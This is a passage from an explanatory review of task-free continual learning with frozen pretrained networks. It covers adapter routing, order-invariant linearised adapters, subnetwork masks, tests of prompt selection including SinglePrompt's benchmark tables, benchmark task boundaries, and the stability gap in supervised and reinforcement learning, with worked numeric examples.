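Newer methods use a large pretrained network with fixed weights to turn each image into a feature vector, so they don't have to model raw images. They then train adapters, which are small sets of added weights such as LoRA's matrices, and use the feature vectors to choose which adapter to apply to each input.

*Latent-LoRA* (2026) reports that pretrained features already separate tasks into distinct clusters, with no further training. The method models each task's cluster as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, then blends the stored adapters, weighting each by the probability that the input belongs to its task. For example, if two tasks are equally common and have features centred on 0 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1, an input with a feature of 1.5 has an 88% probability of belonging to the first task, so the blend would contain 88% of the first adapter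 and 12% of the second.

*The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) describes a similar method, which on CIFAR-100 averages the three adapters whose tasks best match the input. Both methods work without task labels at test time, but they need task boundaries during training to assign data to adapters. *Latent-LoRA*, for example, saves an adapter after every task and never changes it again.

### Updates that do not depend on order

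Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Free Continual Learning via Order-Invariant Linearized Adaptation and Density-Guided Adapter Routing*, distinguish two causes of forgetting in a task-free stream: the data distribution changes, and training on one batch after another is itself sensitive to order. They handle the changing data with routing, and the sensitivity to order with linearised adapters, whose training gives the same result whatever the order of the data.

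To linearise a network is to replace it with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights w₀:

f(x; w₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; w₀) + J(x) · δ

Here δ is the change in the adapter's weights, and J(x) is the rate at which the output for x changes with each weight. J(x) is calculated once, at w₀, so it stays the same throughout training.

Training order can affect even a linear model. The one-weight example is linear, and training it to the optimum of one task and then the other ends at −1 or 1, depending on the order. But when a linear model uses squared error, its optimum can be calculated from running totals, which are the same in any order. Task A has a curvature of 1 and an optimum of 1, and task B has a curvature of 4 and an optimum of −1. The learner adds up the curvatures, 1 + 4 = 5, and the curvatures times the optima, 1 − 4 = −3. Dividing the second total by the first gives −0.6,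 the best weight for both tasks together. With many weights, the total curvature becomes a table with a row and a column for every weight.

Linearity has several costs:

- **Fixed features.** If J(x) is the same for two inputs, training must change the answers to both by the same amount, even if they belong to different classes. The adapter can only reweight what the pretrained network already distinguishes, as in lazy learning.
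- **Limited range.** The approximation holds near the starting weights and gets worse as δ grows.
- **Memory.** An exact solution for 100,000 adapter weights would need a table of 10 billion entries, so practical methods have to use small adapters or approximate the table.
- **Compromise.** The totals count old and new data equally. When two tasks conflict, the result suits neither, as −0.6 does in the example.

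Routing is meant to keep conflicting data apart by sending it to different adapters. Le and colleagues analyse how often their method chooses the wrong adapter, and relate this to how accurately it estimates each adapter's data distribution and how far apart the distributions are. They report higher accuracy and less forgetting than strong task-free methods on several benchmarks.

The nearest-class-mean classifier is a simpler order-invariant learner. It keeps the average feature vector of each class and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average. If the features are fixed, neither order nor boundaries affect the averages. Wang, Deng and colleagues add a trainable prompt for each class to improve the features, but this loses part of that advantage. When a prompt changes, the features of later images change, but the average still includes features calculated with the old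 prompt.

### Recovering an earlier subnetwork

Routing from the input fails when the same input needs different answers in different tasks. McKee, Hazy and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex-Inspired Continual Learning*, address this case with Functional Task Networks, a large population of small, independent networks of which each task uses only some. They find the right subset, or mask, in three steps:

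1. Give each small network an adjustable strength, and use the gradient to find which ones reduce the loss when their strength goes up.
2. Smooth these strengths across a grid, so that neighbouring networks tend to be chosen together.
3. Switch on a fixed number of networks with the highest values and switch off the rest.

If two tasks use separate subsets of the networks, training on one cannot change the networks used for the other. Arranging the networks on a grid makes the search for a subset manageable, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 networks out of 100 but far fewer compact neighbourhoods. For a task the model has already learned, a single gradient step finds its subset again.

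McKee and colleagues tested the method on artificial tasks, on handwritten digits with rearranged pixels, and on digits whose labels changed from task to task. The slower version, with finer smoothing, forgot almost nothing on any of the three, while a faster version retained somewhat less.

However, the model can't recover the subset from the input alone. It needs a small batch of labelled examples, according to *Functional Task Networks*, which describes the same method. When labels change between tasks, no method could identify the subset from the input alone, because a picture of a 3 looks the same in every task. Tasks also arrive in separate blocks. If subsets can't overlap, a population of 1,000 networks with 50 per task has room for only 20 tasks.

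### Testing whether prompt selection helps

Many task-free methods for images use prompts, which are short lists of trainable vectors inserted into the layers of a frozen vision transformer (a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The usual design has a pool of prompts, each with its own key. The method compares the network's feature vector for each image with the keys and uses the prompt with the most similar key. In principle, different kinds of image then train different prompts and interfere less.

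In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) found that prompt selection does not work as intended. In two task-free methods, L2P and MVP, the chosen prompt had little to do with the image's class. A third, MISA, separated the classes slightly better but rarely or never used some of its prompts. Even DualPrompt, which is given task labels in training and assigns one prompt to each task, chose the right one for fewer than half of the test images.

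They then removed selection altogether. The stream, called Si-Blurry, presented CIFAR-100 once. Half of the classes appeared in only one task, and the others overlapped between tasks. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Prompts per layer | How the method chooses | Trainable weights | Average accuracy during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most similar key | 560,000 | 79.9% | 82.1% |
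| 10 | At random | 553,000 | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| 1 | No choice | 138,000 | 81.1% | 82.4% |

Results varied by about two points between runs, so the three versions are effectively tied. A learned choice of prompt did no better than a random one, and nine of the ten prompts were unnecessary.

Park and colleagues built a method, SinglePrompt, on this result. It uses one prompt in each of the first five layers and changes the classifier in two ways. The classifier scores each class by the angle between its weights and the image's features, so a class cannot score higher just because its weights are larger. During training, it ignores every class that is missing from the current batch, so a batch of dogs does not lower the score for cats.

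The next table gives final accuracy on three datasets. Park and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the MISA paper and did not rerun those methods.

| Method | Stored images | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 0 | 23.1% | 22.0% | 16.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 52.8% | 31.0% | 20.7% |
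| L2P | 0 | 41.6% | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| MVP | 0 | 62.6% | 52.8% | 32.0% |
| MISA | 0 | 81.0% | 74.8% | 43.9% |
| SinglePrompt | 0 | 87.5% | 82.9% | 58.9% |
| Replay | 2,000 | 71.8% | 55.1% | 38.1% |
| MISA | 2,000 | 85.3% | 76.4% | 53.6% |
| SinglePrompt | 500 | 85.6% | 74.5% | 53.5% |
| SinglePrompt | 2,000 | 88.3% | 81.7% | 59.9% |

The simplest prompt method beat every more elaborate one. On every dataset, it also did worse with 500 stored images than with none. With 200 classes, 500 images is only two or three per class, and the network may overfit them. Replaying them also brings old classes back into each batch, which partly undoes the masking.

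Most of SinglePrompt's advantage comes from the classifier. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 87.5% to 51.8% without masking, to 82.4% with an ordinary linear classifier, and to 81.3% with LoRA in place of the prompts.

### What the pretrained model contributes

Every run in that comparison started from the same vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, so the experiment cannot show how much the pretraining added. Pretraining alone is not enough, since fine-tuning the whole model on the stream ended at 10.4%. A linear classifier on the frozen model reached only 23.1%, so a learner can forget a great deal in its last layer even if its features never change.

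In Lin, Shao and colleagues' comparison, TPL and HAT both scored roughly 20 points higher with a pretrained model than without one. Those tests were not task-free, but the gap is larger than most differences between competing methods.

The datasets also favour a model pretrained on ImageNet, because Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-R both show ImageNet classes. Before the stream began, the model had already learned from shuffled data to tell these classes apart. It mostly has to attach labels to features it already has, so a high score is weak evidence that it can learn new features without task boundaries. Pretraining on classes absent from the stream would make the test harder and more informative.

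This may also explain why masking works so well. With masking, no gradient step compares two classes that never share a batch. Training can still separate them if the frozen features already do, but it might not if the features are learned from scratch, as in Lesort and colleagues' example of white and black cats and dogs.

### Boundaries left in the benchmarks

Methods described as needing no task information often still receive some of it during training.

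| Method | What the learner does without | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent-LoRA* | Task label at test time | It saves an adapter at the end of each task |
| *The Geometry Is the Memory* | Task label at test time | Training proceeds in 10 or 20 stages |
| Functional Task Networks | Task label | Tasks come in blocks, and a labelled batch identifies them |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues | Labels, boundaries and stored data | The first example of a new class triggers a new prompt |
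| SinglePrompt | Labels, boundaries and stored data | The stream is assembled from tasks, and each batch's classes decide what to train |

The last two methods use only the correct answers, which any supervised learner receives, so they meet the definition of task-free. But class labels can provide much of the same information as task labels. When some classes appear only during one stretch of the stream, the arrival of a new class marks a boundary. There is no such signal when the classes stay the same while the lighting or the correct answers change.

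Si-Blurry has a setting for the share of classes that appear in only one task. Park and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 100%, and SinglePrompt's final accuracy stayed between 86.8% and 88.2%, so the method does not rely on sharp boundaries. But the frozen model is the same in every case, so the result could equally mean that the order of these classes hardly matters once the features are fixed.

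### The stability gap

Tests at the end of each task can miss a failure that happens in between. Suppose a network scores 95% on task 1, falls to 60% shortly after task 2 begins, and is back at 93% when task 2 ends. The end-of-task tests would show only 2 points of forgetting. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) called this sharp drop and recovery the stability gap, and reported it in leading continual learning methods when performance was measured throughout training.

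More replay does not remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports that it occurs even when the network trains on all the old data together with the new. The two-weight example shows how this can happen. Task A's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² and task B's is ½(w₁ + w₂)². After training on A, the weights are (1, 0). The network then trains on the sum of both losses, with a learning rate of 0.1.

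| Steps | Loss on A, training on both tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.002 |
| 100 | under 0.001 |

At the start, A's loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the first step depends only on B's gradient. That step lowers both weights equally, although changing w₁ raises A's loss. A's gradient begins to push w₁ back only after A's loss has risen. The weights end at (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

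The straight line from (1, 0) to (1, −1) would have kept A's loss at zero. Van de Ven describes the same situation in trained networks, where a straight path connects the old weights to the new ones without forgetting, but gradient descent does not follow it.

The stability gap can appear without a change of task. *Chunking* (2023) divided data into ten chunks with no shift in distribution between them, and accuracy dropped suddenly at the start of new chunks in all but one of the plots, where random variation may have hidden the drops. The cause may be the same imbalance between the gradients of old and new images as in Ash and Adams' warm starts. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) lists other settings where researchers have found the gap, including continued pretraining of language models.

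Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this gap in agents that learn from rewards. The agents had to keep a pole balanced, and each of three tasks encoded the pole's position and movement differently. The agents received a task label with every observation and kept practising the old tasks in equal proportion to the new one. The researchers tested them every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task, with 50 random seeds.

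All four learning algorithms showed a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after at least one switch, followed by partial or full recovery. The agents had task labels and unlimited access to the old tasks, so a lack of labels or data does not explain the drop. With two of the algorithms, performance on task 1 stayed high along the straight line between the weights before and after the switch, as in the two-weight example, but with the other two it fell along that line as well. A straight path that preserves performance therefore does not always exist.

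### Making the gap smaller

Some remedies change how the optimizer behaves when the task switches. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the stability gap clearest with Adam and momentum, whose stored averages carry the weights too far after a switch. Resetting those averages at the switch often helped, but it cannot fully solve the problem, because Pusch and colleagues saw the gap both with and without resets.

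*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a way to introduce a new task gradually, by raising the weight of its examples from zero over a set number of steps. This made the drop much smaller. Similarly, in the two-weight example, counting B's loss a tenth as much lowers the highest loss on A from 0.041 to 0.003, but learning B then takes about four times as many steps.

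Both remedies require knowing when the task switches. A task-free learner would have to detect the switch, and if it does so a few dozen steps late, the worst of the drop may already have happened. The learner could instead take small steps all the time, but it would then learn everything more slowly.

A temporary failure may matter little if the network is used only after training. It matters more for a system that works while it learns, such as a robot or a car. Van de Ven adds that someone who controls the training stream could cause such a failure on purpose, and that relearning lost skills wastes computation.

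A task-free stream has no natural point for a test, so researchers have to measure performance throughout. Park and colleagues do this by averaging accuracy over training, but an average can hide a short drop. Recording the lowest accuracy after each change in the data would show the drop if the tests are frequent enough.

### Looking for the gap in people

In a November 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, researchers in Groningen and Leuven ask whether people also have a stability gap, briefly forgetting an old skill when they start to learn something new, even if they keep practising the old one. The University of Groningen's news report on the article, *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), compares replay to a student taking French refresher lessons while starting Spanish. If the student had a stability gap, their French would get worse for a while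 despite the lessons.

In the March 2026 lecture, van de Ven treated this as an open question and outlined an experiment. People would learn one task until they did it well, then practise it alongside a second. Tests on the first task would show whether performance dipped and recovered. Flesch and colleagues' gardening game could not have detected such a dip, because players were tested only after all the training, and those who learned in long blocks did not practise the first garden while learning the second.

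A dip in people's performance on a first task when they start a second would not prove that brains learn by gradient descent, because confusion between two similar tasks could produce the same curve. The dip's size and timing could be more informative, for example if it shrank when the second task was introduced gradually, as it does in networks. A doctoral project on this question runs from 2024 to 2029, according to the University of Groningen's *Temporary Forgetting* page.
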